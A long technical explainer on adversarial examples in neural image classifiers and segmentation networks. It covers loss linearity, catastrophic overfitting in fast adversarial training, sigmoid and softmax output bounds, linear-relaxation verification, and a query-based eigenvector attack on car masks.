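Doubling the slope halves the distance, and so does raising the curvature from 0 to 4. In the last row, where the slope is tiny, using only the gradient would overestimate the safe distance by a factor of about 15. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore warn that small gradients can give a false sense of security. When the gradient points in some other direction, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it.

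Confusion also arises because the researchers measured different functions. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits, whereas CURE and LLR make the loss more linear. A model can have exactly linear logits and a strongly curved loss. In the 10,000-input example, the logit is perfectly linear, but the attack raised the loss by 2.5 when the linear approximation predicted only 0.38, so γ is at least 2.12.

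A nearly linear loss is a much stronger property than a nearly linear logit, because the standard loss can't be negative. Suppose a perturbation δ raises the loss by ∇ℓ(x)·δ according to the linear approximation. The opposite perturbation, −δ, is also within the budget, and it should lower the loss by the same amount. Since the loss can't fall below 0 and the approximation is wrong by at most γ, the predicted rise can't exceed ℓ(x) + γ. Combining this with Qin and colleagues' bound gives

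ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ

A loss that is both low and nearly linear must also be nearly flat. For example, if an image has a loss of 0.1 and γ is also 0.1, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above 0.4. The correct class then keeps a probability of at least 67%, so the attack fails.

Qin and colleagues likewise argue that, for standard losses and under some approximations, reducing γ and the ordinary loss is enough to reduce the loss under attack. Their experiments supported this, although adding the slope penalty worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet. Making a network more robust also seems to make its loss more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes an ImageNet network trained with a penalty on the size of its loss gradient. Between randomly perturbed copies of an image, that network's loss deviated from linearity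 about a hundredth as much as an ordinary network's. An adversarially trained network's loss was even more linear.

The 2014 explanation is therefore right that steep, nearly linear logits make a model vulnerable. But the vulnerability comes from the steepness, and making the function more nonlinear is a poor way to remove that steepness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

When a network trained on FGSM examples becomes less linear, it can end up robust to FGSM but not to PGD. This collapse, which Teymourian and colleagues studied, is called catastrophic overfitting. It is a failure of fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one gradient step per image.

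Training against FGSM favors a low loss at one point near each image, where the FGSM step ends. The network can get there by becoming flat around the image, which makes it robust, or by bending the loss so that FGSM oversteps the peak. Bending the loss makes adversarial examples harder to find with a single gradient but doesn't remove them. The γ values of around 10 that Qin and colleagues measured after training against one or two steps are a sign of the same bending.

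Goodfellow and colleagues got their 17.9% error rate by testing an FGSM-trained network with FGSM, so on its own it couldn't rule out this kind of failure. The network also misclassified only 19.6% of adversarial examples made for the original network, which is a partial check because those examples don't depend on the FGSM-trained network's gradients. But they didn't test it with a multi-step attack.

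*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse begins, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. Training with a penalty on these abnormal examples prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a remedy in 2020 that acts on the gradient's direction. Their method, gradient alignment, adds the penalty

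1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. It ignores their lengths, which FGSM doesn't use. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) instead penalises the error of the linear approximation at the end of the FGSM step. This is cheaper than LLR, which has to search for the worst point.

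Other remedies change the attack used in training. According to Teymourian and colleagues, Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse. Later methods added more noise or chose a separate step size for each image. A 2025 method bases the step size on how closely the random starting noise matches the direction of the gradient.

Researchers still disagree about what changes inside the network:

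- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measured how far a network relied on features that several classes share. After the collapse, this measure plummeted, which suggests that the network had forgotten nearly all such features.
- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to react to. On this view, the FGSM perturbation itself serves as the pattern.
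- *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a gradual drift in the weights that doesn't appear in the training loss.

These accounts could all be true, since drift in the weights could be how a network comes to detect the perturbation and lose its shared features.

### Where does the slope come from?

The steepness of a network's logits relative to the gaps between them may explain why it is vulnerable, but not why training produces such steep slopes in directions that people barely notice. Several newer accounts address this question, and some are offered as alternatives to the linear explanation.

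Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, argue that linearity can't be the explanation, because every classifier, including the best possible one, tolerates random noise better than noise chosen to fool it. They instead blame the angle of the network's gradient. An ideal classifier would respond to the direction from an image to the nearest image of another class, but a network's gradient often points almost at right angles to that direction. If θ is the angle between the gradient and that direction, and the gradient has a similar length everywhere, an attacker who follows the gradient has to move the image only about cos θ times the distance between the two images.

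They tested this on small networks with 12 inputs, comparing the fraction their theory predicted with the fraction they measured after training. In one run, the predicted fraction was 0.148 and the measured fraction was 0.166, so the attacker needed about a sixth of the perturbation that would fool the ideal classifier. The prediction was about this close in nine of the ten runs they list. In the other, the trained weights didn't have the form the theory assumes, and the prediction failed.

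The networks in this test had no activation functions, so they were exactly linear. Gao and colleagues' theorem for non-linear networks also assumes that the linear approximation is accurate close to the image. Their account, like Tanay and Griffin's, therefore contradicts only the idea that linearity alone is enough to cause adversarial examples. The angle Gao and colleagues measure plays much the same role as the tilt of the boundary in Tanay and Griffin's account.

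Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a texture, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together.

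Their toy model stores up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. If all 100 directions have length 1, the root mean square of the overlaps (dot products) between them must be at least 0.2. Suppose one feature overlaps by exactly 0.2 with each of the other 99, and an attacker changes every input by 0.05. The feature's value before the bias and the ReLU then changes by up to 0.05 × (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 1.04, compared with 0.05 if there were no overlap.

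Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models on data that varied in how rare its features were. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each network's internal outputs from a few features at a time. It was more accurate for robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't tell how large a part it plays in real networks.

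This account fits well with the linear one. The interference is a sum of many small terms, the same dot product that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and superposition would explain why so many of the terms have nothing to do with the correct answer. However, recomputing the gradient evidently lets an attacker exploit interference that a single step misses. In the last of the four groups of layers, clean images activated an average of 126 features, FGSM examples 128, and PGD examples 351.

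Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the number of input dimensions. In theorems based on concentration of measure, nearly every point in a space of many dimensions lies close to any region that fills a fair share of the space. If each class of images is spread widely enough, adversarial examples are then inevitable for any classifier, linear or not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption on three sets of photographs and generated images and found that each class's share of the space shrinks at least exponentially as the images get larger. With their figures, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below 0, so it does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist.

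Larger images were still easier to attack. The researchers trained 192 networks and compared the most robust one at each image size. From the smallest images to the largest, the mean squared change needed to fool it fell about 6-fold on one dataset and more than 20-fold on another. Tanay and Griffin's argument about linear classifiers predicts no fall, and the √n rule predicts a 39-fold fall. The results lie in between, as they would if the networks' gradients only partly matched the images. Input dimension can therefore be part of the linear explanation, as the n in the sum, but it doesn't determine vulnerability by itself.

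*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* challenges the linear account most directly. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The researchers sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until confidence passed 90%. They estimated the set's effective dimension from how evenly the samples varied across directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A set that fills almost every dimension passes close to nearly every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set.

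If this explanation is right, robust networks should have manifolds with fewer dimensions. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. Manifolds with fewer dimensions were also farther from randomly chosen images. For a few classes whose manifolds had the fewest dimensions, the samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise. However, the researchers didn't change the dimension directly, so adversarial training may have reduced both the dimension and the vulnerability without one causing the other.

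The figure for ordinary networks also fits the linear account. If a score is exactly linear, the inputs above a given confidence fill one side of a flat boundary, a region with as many dimensions as the whole space. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network behaved much like this, confidently assigning 98% of noise images to some digit. The most robust networks fit the account less well. If they resemble other adversarially trained networks, their loss is close to linear within the perturbation budget, but their confident regions have only 250 effective dimensions, so they must depart from linearity farther out.

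Steep slopes could still explain why a short step succeeds, despite the researchers' objection that PGD outperforms FGSM. Their measurements of dimension are also compatible with this explanation.

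## How much can an attacker change an output that passes through a sigmoid?

When a network ends in a sigmoid, the attacker changes the output by changing the logit. Here B is the largest change in the logit that the attacker can cause within the perturbation budget. For a linear logit with weights w and an ℓ∞ budget of ε, B is exactly ε‖w‖₁. For a deep network, B is hard to compute, but the limits below hold for any value of B.

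### A limit from the slope

Differentiating σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) gives

σ′(z) = e^−z / (1 + e^−z)² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

If the output is p, the sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which equals ¼ − (p − ½)². The slope therefore has a maximum of ¼, at p = 0.5, where the logit is 0. At a logit of 3, it is 0.045.

Since the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼ everywhere, a logit change of B moves the output by at most B/4. Unlike a linear approximation, this bound holds for steps of any size. If B is 0.4, the output moves by at most 0.1. If B is 5, the bound is 1.25, which is no help because the output can never move by more than 1.

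A better limit takes into account that the steep part of the curve is short. A logit change of B has the most effect when it is centred on 0, running from B/2 to −B/2. Shifting it to either side would replace a steeper stretch of the curve with a flatter one. The output then changes by

σ(B/2) − σ(−B/2) = tanh(B/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For B = 1 this is 0.245, barely less than B/4. For B = 5 it is 0.848, and for B = 10 it is 0.987. The attack in the 10,000-input example was the worst case for B = 5, because it moved the logit from 2.5 to −2.5.

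Cohen and Fausti (2023) proved a more general version for any two probability distributions in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*. They take the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's two probabilities, and define H as the largest of these logarithms minus the smallest. No event's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than tanh(H/4), and some pairs reach this limit. With only two outcomes, H is the size of the change in the logit.

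The starting point sets a limit as well. An output of p can fall by at most p and rise by at most 1 − p, however far the logit moves. For a yes-or-no output, a formula in Cohen and Fausti's proof gives the exact rise when the logit goes up by B:

p(1 − p)(e^B − 1) / (1 + p(e^B − 1))

The linear approximation of the sigmoid predicts p(1 − p)B instead. The two agree when B is small.

### The same push from three starting points

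Suppose the attacker can lower the logit by 5. The result depends heavily on where the logit starts:

| Starting logit | Output before | Output predicted from the slope | Actual output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.727 | 0.119 | −0.833 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.007 | −0.493 |
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.178 | 0.0003 | −0.047 |

The logit moves by exactly 5 each time, so all the error in the predictions comes from linearising the sigmoid. Two of the predicted outputs are negative, which is impossible for a sigmoid.

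The slope is the same at 3 and at −3, so the linear approximation predicts a fall of 0.226 from both. The actual fall from 3 is almost 18 times the actual fall from −3. The logit that starts at 3 passes through the steep part of the curve, which the approximation misses because it uses only the small slope at the starting point. The output at −3 is already close to 0, so it can fall very little as the logit moves further into the flat end.

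Saturation therefore limits how much the output changes when an attacker pushes the sigmoid's input further into the flat end. But overturning a confident, correct answer means pushing the input back through the steep part, where the output changes quickly, so the flatness around the starting point offers little protection.

An attacker can change the output much less when the logit starts far enough from 0. If it starts at 10, a change of −5 lowers it to 5, and the output falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. In general, if the starting logit exceeds B by m, the output stays at or above σ(m). This protection comes from the logit starting farther from 0 than the attacker can move it, so a model without a sigmoid would have it too.

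Making the logits larger doesn't by itself create such a margin. If an engineer multiplies the last layer's weights and bias by 10, a logit of 3 becomes 30 and the output is extremely saturated. But the attacker's change of −5 becomes −50, and the logit ends at −20. The output now falls from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly 0, which is worse than before. (The scaling also makes the gradient of the loss vanish at the starting point, so an attack that relies on this gradient may fail even though the adversarial example is still there.)

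### Why the answer flips at the same input

The sigmoid is monotonic, so a larger logit always gives a larger output. A threshold t on the output is therefore equivalent to a threshold of ln(t/(1 − t)) on the logit. For example, setting an alarm to sound when the probability exceeds 0.9 is equivalent to setting it to sound when the logit exceeds about 2.2.

Removing the sigmoid and converting the threshold therefore does not change the model's answer on any input. The model has the same adversarial examples with and without the sigmoid, and the smallest successful perturbation is the same size.

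Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, suggest that the sigmoid helps limit how much an attacker can change the output. In their example, a linear classifier with a sigmoid gives class "A" a probability of 12%. The attacker raises this to 82% by adding 0.5 to some pixels and subtracting 0.5 from others. They argue that the probability could change more with a linear activation function.

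Converted to logits, 12% is about −2 and 82% is about 1.5, so the attack moved the logit by 3.5. Comparing this with the 0.70 change in probability means little, because a linear output isn't a probability. A logit change of 3.5 can change a sigmoid's output by at most tanh(0.875), or 0.704, so the attack came very close to the limit. The logit also changed sign, so the classifier's answer flipped, as it would have without the sigmoid.

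The same reasoning applies when a network has several sigmoid outputs and chooses the class with the largest. Lin, Yang and colleagues study such networks in *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming*, and call a network robust on a set of inputs if the right class's output is larger than every other output for every input in the set. Every output passes through the same increasing function, so the class with the largest output also has the largest logit. The last layer of sigmoids therefore doesn't affect whether the network is robust in this sense.

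### What the sigmoid limits

Whether the limit is useful depends on what happens to the output next:

| Quantity | Largest change when the logit moves by up to B | Is there a ceiling as B grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | tanh(B/4) | Yes, 1 |
| Mask value of one pixel | tanh(B/4) | Yes, 1 |
| Control signal, scaled to a range of width R | R tanh(B/4) | Yes, R |
| Logit | B | No |
| Log loss | Less than B | No |
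| Label | Flips if the logit crosses the threshold | Not applicable |

If the correct answer is "yes", the log loss is −ln σ(z), where z is the logit. Its slope has magnitude 1 − σ(z), which is always below 1, so lowering the logit by B raises the loss by less than B. The loss can still grow without limit as the logit falls.

The attack that changes the probability least can raise the loss most. When an attack lowers the logit by 5, the loss rises by 2.08 from a starting logit of 3, by 4.31 from 0, and by 4.95 from −3, while the drop in probability gets smaller in the same order. In the last case the probability barely moves, but the loss rises by almost the maximum of 5 because the logarithm undoes the flattening at the low end of the sigmoid.

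A control signal bounded by a sigmoid is safe only if every value within the bounds is safe at that moment. Suppose a network controls a car's brakes through a sigmoid, with 0 for no braking and 1 for full braking. An attacker can't push the output past full braking, but can still cause full braking on an empty motorway or no braking in front of a pedestrian.

For a mask, the limit applies to each pixel separately. If each value in a 256 by 256 mask rises by 0.1, their sum rises by about 6,554, so a doctor who estimates a tumour's area by adding up the values would see a large change. Thresholding the mask at 0.5 first would remove the limit, because each pixel would then be either 0 or 1, and a small change near the threshold could flip it.

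### Linear, softmax and tanh outputs

Other output functions give different limits. A linear output passes on the whole change in the logit, however large. Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and its maximum slope is 1 instead of ¼. Near z = 0, where it is steepest, tanh gives almost no more protection against small changes than a linear output, but its output can never change by more than 2.

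With a softmax, each probability depends on all the logits. An attacker can lower the probability of "panda" by raising the "gibbon" logit, without changing the "panda" logit. The derivative of class i's probability pᵢ with respect to its own logit is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the same as for a sigmoid. The derivative with respect to another logit zⱼ is −pᵢpⱼ. The absolute values of all the derivatives of pᵢ sum to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most ½.

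If each logit moves by at most B, each softmax probability can move by at most B/2. This is twice the limit for a sigmoid, because the attacker can lower one logit by B and raise another by B, which changes the gap between them by 2B. Cohen and Fausti's theorem gives the tighter limit tanh(B/2).

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the factor of ½ holds in every ℓp norm and that no smaller factor works. Many earlier papers had assumed a factor of 1, and one had reported ¼. Nair also made small random changes to softmax inputs in real networks and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. In the language model GPT-2, which uses softmax inside its layers, the ratio reached 0.4999. For the classification logits of ResNet-50, an image classifier, it stayed well below ½.

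The following table compares the four functions when no logit moves by more than B:

| Output function | Range | Largest change | With B = 0.4 | With B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Unlimited | B | 0.4 | 5 |
| Tanh | −1 to 1 | 2 tanh(B/2) | 0.395 | 1.973 |
| Softmax, one probability | 0 to 1 | tanh(B/2) | 0.197 | 0.987 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | tanh(B/4) | 0.100 | 0.848 |

The figures in the table depend on the scale of the logits, so they don't establish that the sigmoid is safest. Nair shows that multiplying the logits by λ before the softmax changes the factor of ½ to λ/2. For a sigmoid, ¼ becomes λ/4 in the same way. Networks trained with different output functions may also learn logits on different scales, so B itself may differ.

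A softmax with many classes also saturates later than a sigmoid. In one of Nair's examples, one of n logits is ln(n − 1) and the others are 0, so the leading class has a probability of 0.5, where its slope is steepest. With 1,000 classes, the leading logit is ln 999, or about 6.9. A sigmoid with the same logit gives 0.999 and is nearly flat.

### Noise images and independent sigmoids

The outputs of independent sigmoids, unlike softmax probabilities, can all be close to 0 at once. A classifier with one sigmoid per class can therefore give every class a low probability when an image belongs to none of them.

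Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with their 10,000 noise images. Their maxout network with a softmax had mistakenly given some class a probability above 0.5 on 98.35% of them. When they replaced the softmax with ten independent sigmoids, the error rate fell to 68%, and the average confidence in the mistakes fell from 92.8% to 87.9%.

The improvement can't come from bounded outputs, because softmax and sigmoid outputs both stay between 0 and 1. It more likely comes from the different condition for a mistake. With a softmax, one logit only has to be well ahead of the others, even if all of them are negative. With independent sigmoids, at least one logit has to be above 0. With ten classes, that can still easily happen by accident. If the logits were independent and each had an 11% chance of being positive, the error rate would be about 68%.

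These images were random noise, not chosen by an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network that made no mistakes on such noise and classified clean digits as well as before, but a single FGSM step from a noise image could still fool it.

### Enclosing the sigmoid between straight lines

All these limits depend on B, the true largest change in the logit. An attack gives only a lower bound on B, because a better attack might move the logit further. Verification tools instead search for a proof that no perturbation within the budget can move an output beyond a stated limit.

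A verifier starts with the range of each input and works out a range for each unit, layer by layer. Because the sigmoid is monotonic, a unit whose total input lies between l and u has an output between σ(l) and σ(u), a fact Lin and colleagues use in their method. These bounds are enough for a final probability. If a verifier proves that the logit stays between 1 and 7, the probability stays between 0.731 and 0.999.

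For sigmoids in the hidden layers, ranges alone lose too much information. Suppose two hidden units always have the same total z, somewhere between −2 and 2, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. But a verifier that uses only the range of each output, 0.119 to 0.881, must allow for any difference between −0.762 and 0.762.

Verifiers therefore enclose the curve between two straight lines, one above and one below, over the interval from l to u. Both lines are functions of z, so the verifier can track how the units vary together. In the example, the two lines are parallel and about 0.054 apart. When the verifier subtracts one unit from the other, the terms in z cancel, so it can prove that the difference lies between −0.054 and 0.054.

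LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe how their tool chooses the lines:

- If the whole interval is above 0, the slope of the sigmoid keeps falling. The chord, which joins the two ends of the curve, lies below it, and any tangent lies above it.
- If the whole interval is below 0, the slope keeps rising, so the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.
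- If the interval contains 0, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at a point to the right of 0. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of 0. No algebraic formula gives the points of contact, so the tool searches for them.

The gap between the lines shows how much precision the verifier loses at one unit:

| Interval for the unit's total | True range of the output | Gap between the lines |
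|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.009 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.054 |
| −6 to 6 | 0.002 to 0.998 | 0.32 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.9975 to 0.9997 | 0.0005 |

Saturation makes the bounds very tight when the whole interval lies in one flat end, such as from 6 to 8. It makes them loose when the interval runs from one flat end to the other, because no straight line can follow both the flat parts and the steep part. Over the interval from −6 to 6, the upper line reaches 1.32, although the sigmoid never exceeds 1.

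Lin and colleagues avoid such impossible values by using the limits σ(l) and σ(u) as well as their lines. The lines are parallel to the tangent at the middle of the interval, which works well for short intervals. On the interval from −6 to 6, the lines would be about 2 apart, so the bounds would come almost entirely from σ(l) and σ(u).

The lines that fit a single unit best don't always give the best result for the whole network. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small network whose two hidden sigmoids have totals between −2 and 2. The network is robust if the right output minus the wrong one is always positive. With the lines that enclose the smallest area around the curve, the proven minimum of this difference was only −0.079. Tangents at the two ends of the curve enclose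 a larger area but raised the minimum to 0.177. The upper tangent ends exactly at the sigmoid's true maximum of 0.881, whereas the upper line of the smallest-area pair rises to 0.935. Choosing the lines for the network as a whole raised the proven minimum to 0.307.

Zhang and colleagues also compared existing tools on 20 sigmoid networks. One tool proved larger safe perturbations on 13 of them and another on the other 7, although both used lines that their designers considered tight.

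When the lines are too loose, a verifier may find an apparent adversarial example that the real network classifies correctly. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses these false examples to tighten the bounds. At each sigmoid where the false example is off the curve, the method can add a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve and exclude the false point. On one network with sigmoid units, this raised the number of images proved robust from 57 to 96 out of 99, and the average time per proof from 136 to 324 seconds. Three other networks had smaller gains of between 7 and 13 images.

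Another remedy is to split a wide interval and bound each piece separately. Splitting the interval from −6 to 6 at −2 and 2 reduces the gap from 0.32 to about 0.05 in every piece, but the verifier must then check three cases for that unit, and the total number of cases triples with each additional unit split this way. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes a method that estimates which unit is most worth splitting and takes good splitting points from a precomputed table. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the international verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

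Recurrent networks, which process sequences, add a difficulty because they multiply a sigmoid by a tanh. The product depends on two totals, so a verifier has to enclose a curved surface instead of a curve. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) develops tighter linear bounds for these products.

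## What happens in practice when a large perturbation meets a sigmoid output?

If a perturbation is large enough, the linear approximation predicts outputs that a sigmoid can't produce. Shibata, Hanaoka and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *On the Matrix-Free Generation of Adversarial Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks*. They attacked a segmentation network that marks the cars in street photographs, using a sigmoid to give each pixel a probability of belonging to a car.

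### A pattern meant to pass through the network

The network's output, called a mask, has one value for each pixel of the photograph. Shibata and colleagues added the same perturbation to all three colour channels, so the perturbation and the mask both have n = 184,320 numbers and the Jacobian J is square. They looked for a pattern v of length 1 that J only stretches, shrinks or inverts:

Jv = λv

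Such a v is called an eigenvector of J, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the attacker adds δv to the photograph, where δ sets the size of the perturbation, the linear approximation predicts

f(x + δv) ≈ f(x) + δλv

With λ = 10, the pattern should reappear in the mask at ten times its original strength. With λ = −10, it should also be inverted.

J has about 34 billion entries, but the usual algorithms for finding leading eigenvectors never need them individually. They only need the product Jv for each vector v they try. An attacker who can't see inside the network can estimate that product from two queries, using a small step h:

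Jv ≈ (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h

Taking the difference cancels the quadratic part of the remainder, so the estimate is more accurate than one from a single step. Shibata and colleagues needed an average of 39 queries per photograph, whereas estimating J column by column would have taken 368,640. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) supports this kind of estimate, since its attacks on image classifiers worked essentially as well with a Jacobian estimated from queries as with the exact one.

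The queries require very fine control of the input. A vector of length 1 with 184,320 entries has a typical entry of about 0.0023, and h was 0.0001, so each query changed a typical pixel by about 0.0000002. An ordinary 8-bit image can't record a change that small, and in 32-bit arithmetic it is close to the rounding error.

### The damage to the masks

Shibata and colleagues tested the attack on 233 street photographs. They scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true car regions, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect mask scores 1. The average score was 0.83 with random noise added and 0.25 with the leading eigenvector added at the same magnitude. In the example they show, most of the car area disappeared from the mask.

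Four other versions of the network gave similar results, with scores between 0.25 and 0.44 under attack and between 0.75 and 0.83 under random noise. The leading eigenvalues ranged from −30.5 to 28.3.

The attacked photographs also looked more like the originals than the noisy ones did. Their average SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.86, compared with 0.11 for the noisy photographs. But SSIM averages over many small regions, and the eigenvector was concentrated around the cars, so the score can be high even if those areas changed a lot.

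### Why the prediction had to fail

The pattern did not reappear in the mask as the formula predicts. Shibata and colleagues suggested that δ may have been too large for the linear approximation, and that the sigmoids may have limited the output.

The sigmoids must have limited the change in the mask. Shibata and colleagues set δ to 0.002n, or about 369. The root-mean-square (RMS) entry of v is 1/√n, so the perturbation changed the photograph by an RMS amount of 369/√184,320 = 0.86 per pixel. For one photograph they report a leading eigenvalue of −14.5, so the linear approximation predicts an RMS change in its mask of 0.86 × 14.5, or about 12. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the actual RMS change can't exceed 1. The prediction was therefore at least 12 times too large, whatever happened inside the network.

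The logits may well have departed from their own linear approximation too, because the perturbation was probably large. The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values, but noise of 0.86 would barely have affected SSIM on a scale from 0 to 255, so the scale was probably only a few units wide. That would make the perturbation several times larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 of the range. The study recorded only the final mask, so we can't separate the two causes.

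The linear prediction can also be too small, because a large perturbation can move a confident pixel's logit from the flat part of the sigmoid back through the steep part. So within the same mask, the prediction can be far too large at uncertain pixels and far too small at confident ones.

### How the sigmoid shapes the eigenvector

The sigmoid also affects where the perturbation falls. By the chain rule, which Balda and colleagues write out for a whole network, each row of J is the gradient of that pixel's logit multiplied by the sigmoid's slope p(1 − p), where p is the pixel's probability. Combined with Jv = λv, this gives

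vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(∇zᵢ·v) / λ

where zᵢ is the logit of pixel i. If the network is nearly certain about a pixel, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is close to 0. Unless that pixel's logit is extremely sensitive to v, the eigenvector is then close to 0 there too.

An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue should therefore fall mostly on uncertain pixels, such as those at the edges of objects. This fits Shibata and colleagues' observation that the perturbation lay mainly around the cars. They thought it might work by obscuring or accentuating the edges. The formula explains its position more simply. The perturbation can still change logits elsewhere, however, because each logit depends on many pixels of the photograph.

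### Smaller eigenvalues did more damage

Shibata and colleagues found that an eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue did more damage to the mask, although under the linear approximation it should change the mask less. The eigenvalues below come from one photograph, while the SSIM and Dice scores are averages over the whole test set.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Predicted RMS change in the mask | SSIM | Dice |
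|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −14.5 | 12.5 | 0.860 | 0.251 |
| 2nd | −11.7 | 10.0 | 0.838 | 0.201 |
| 3rd | −10.2 | 8.8 | 0.822 | 0.145 |
| 4th | 9.53 | 8.2 | 0.799 | 0.129 |
| 10th | −6.87 | 5.9 | 0.707 | 0.109 |
| 20th | −5.62 | 4.8 | 0.590 | 0.095 |

Every prediction in the table is far above the limit of 1, so the size of the prediction no longer indicates how much the mask changes. Once a pixel has flipped, pushing its logit further has almost no effect, so the damage depends mostly on how many pixels flip. Suppose one perturbation moves 1,000 logits by 50 each, and another moves 10,000 logits by 10 each. The first changes the logits more in ℓ2 norm (about 1,580 compared with 1,000), but if a change of 10 is enough to flip a pixel, the second flips ten times as many.

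The SSIM scores fit this explanation. All the perturbations had the same ℓ2 length, but the later ones altered the structure of the photographs more, as they would if they covered more of the image. So they damaged the masks more partly because they also damaged the photographs more. Non-linearity inside the network could also have changed the ranking.

### Were they eigenvectors?

Shibata and colleagues used an eigenvalue solver designed for symmetric matrices. If the Jacobian were symmetric, input pixel A would affect mask pixel B exactly as much as input pixel B affects mask pixel A. They acknowledge that networks don't generally have this property, but they chose the solver because a non-symmetric matrix can have complex eigenvectors, which can't be added to a photograph. They describe the result as an approximate solution.

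The solver's guarantees don't apply to a non-symmetric matrix, so Jv may not equal λv even though the solver reported convergence. If they differ, the pattern would fail to reappear in the mask even with a tiny δ and no saturation, which is a third possible reason for the failed prediction. One more pair of queries would give Jv to compare with λv, but the paper doesn't report this check.

Even an exact eigenvector needn't be the most harmful perturbation. For example, a Jacobian with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has eigenvectors only along (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, so a perturbation in that direction keeps its length. The perturbation (0, 1) is as long as (1, 0), but it changes the output by (4, 1), which is more than four times as long.

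Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) show in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that, for a fixed ℓ2 budget, a perturbation along the leading right singular vector of J (the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ) produces the largest linear change. In the example, this vector is about (0.23, 0.97), and J stretches perturbations along it by a factor of 4.24.

An attacker who can only query the network can't find this vector by the same method, because paired queries give products with J but not with Jᵀ. Backpropagation gives products with Jᵀ, but it requires access to the network's weights. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) describes an attack that computes the leading singular vectors of a substitute network with known weights and tries them on the target.

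The choice of vector matters more in some networks than in others. *JIVE* (2026) compared the two kinds in several image generators and found that the leading eigenvector and the leading singular vectors were closely aligned in generators that build an image in many steps, but less so in distilled versions, which are trained using other models to work in fewer steps. Random perturbations generally did not change the final image meaningfully, because most of their length lay along directions that the Jacobian barely amplifies. This may also explain why the car masks changed so little under random noise.

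### What the logits would reveal

Recording the values before the sigmoid would separate the possible causes. The test has three steps:

1. Estimate how fast the logits change along v, using paired queries with a small h. Call this list of rates u.
2. Record the logits at x and at x + δv, and compare the difference with δu.
3. Apply the sigmoid to the predicted logits z(x) + δu, and compare the result with the actual mask.

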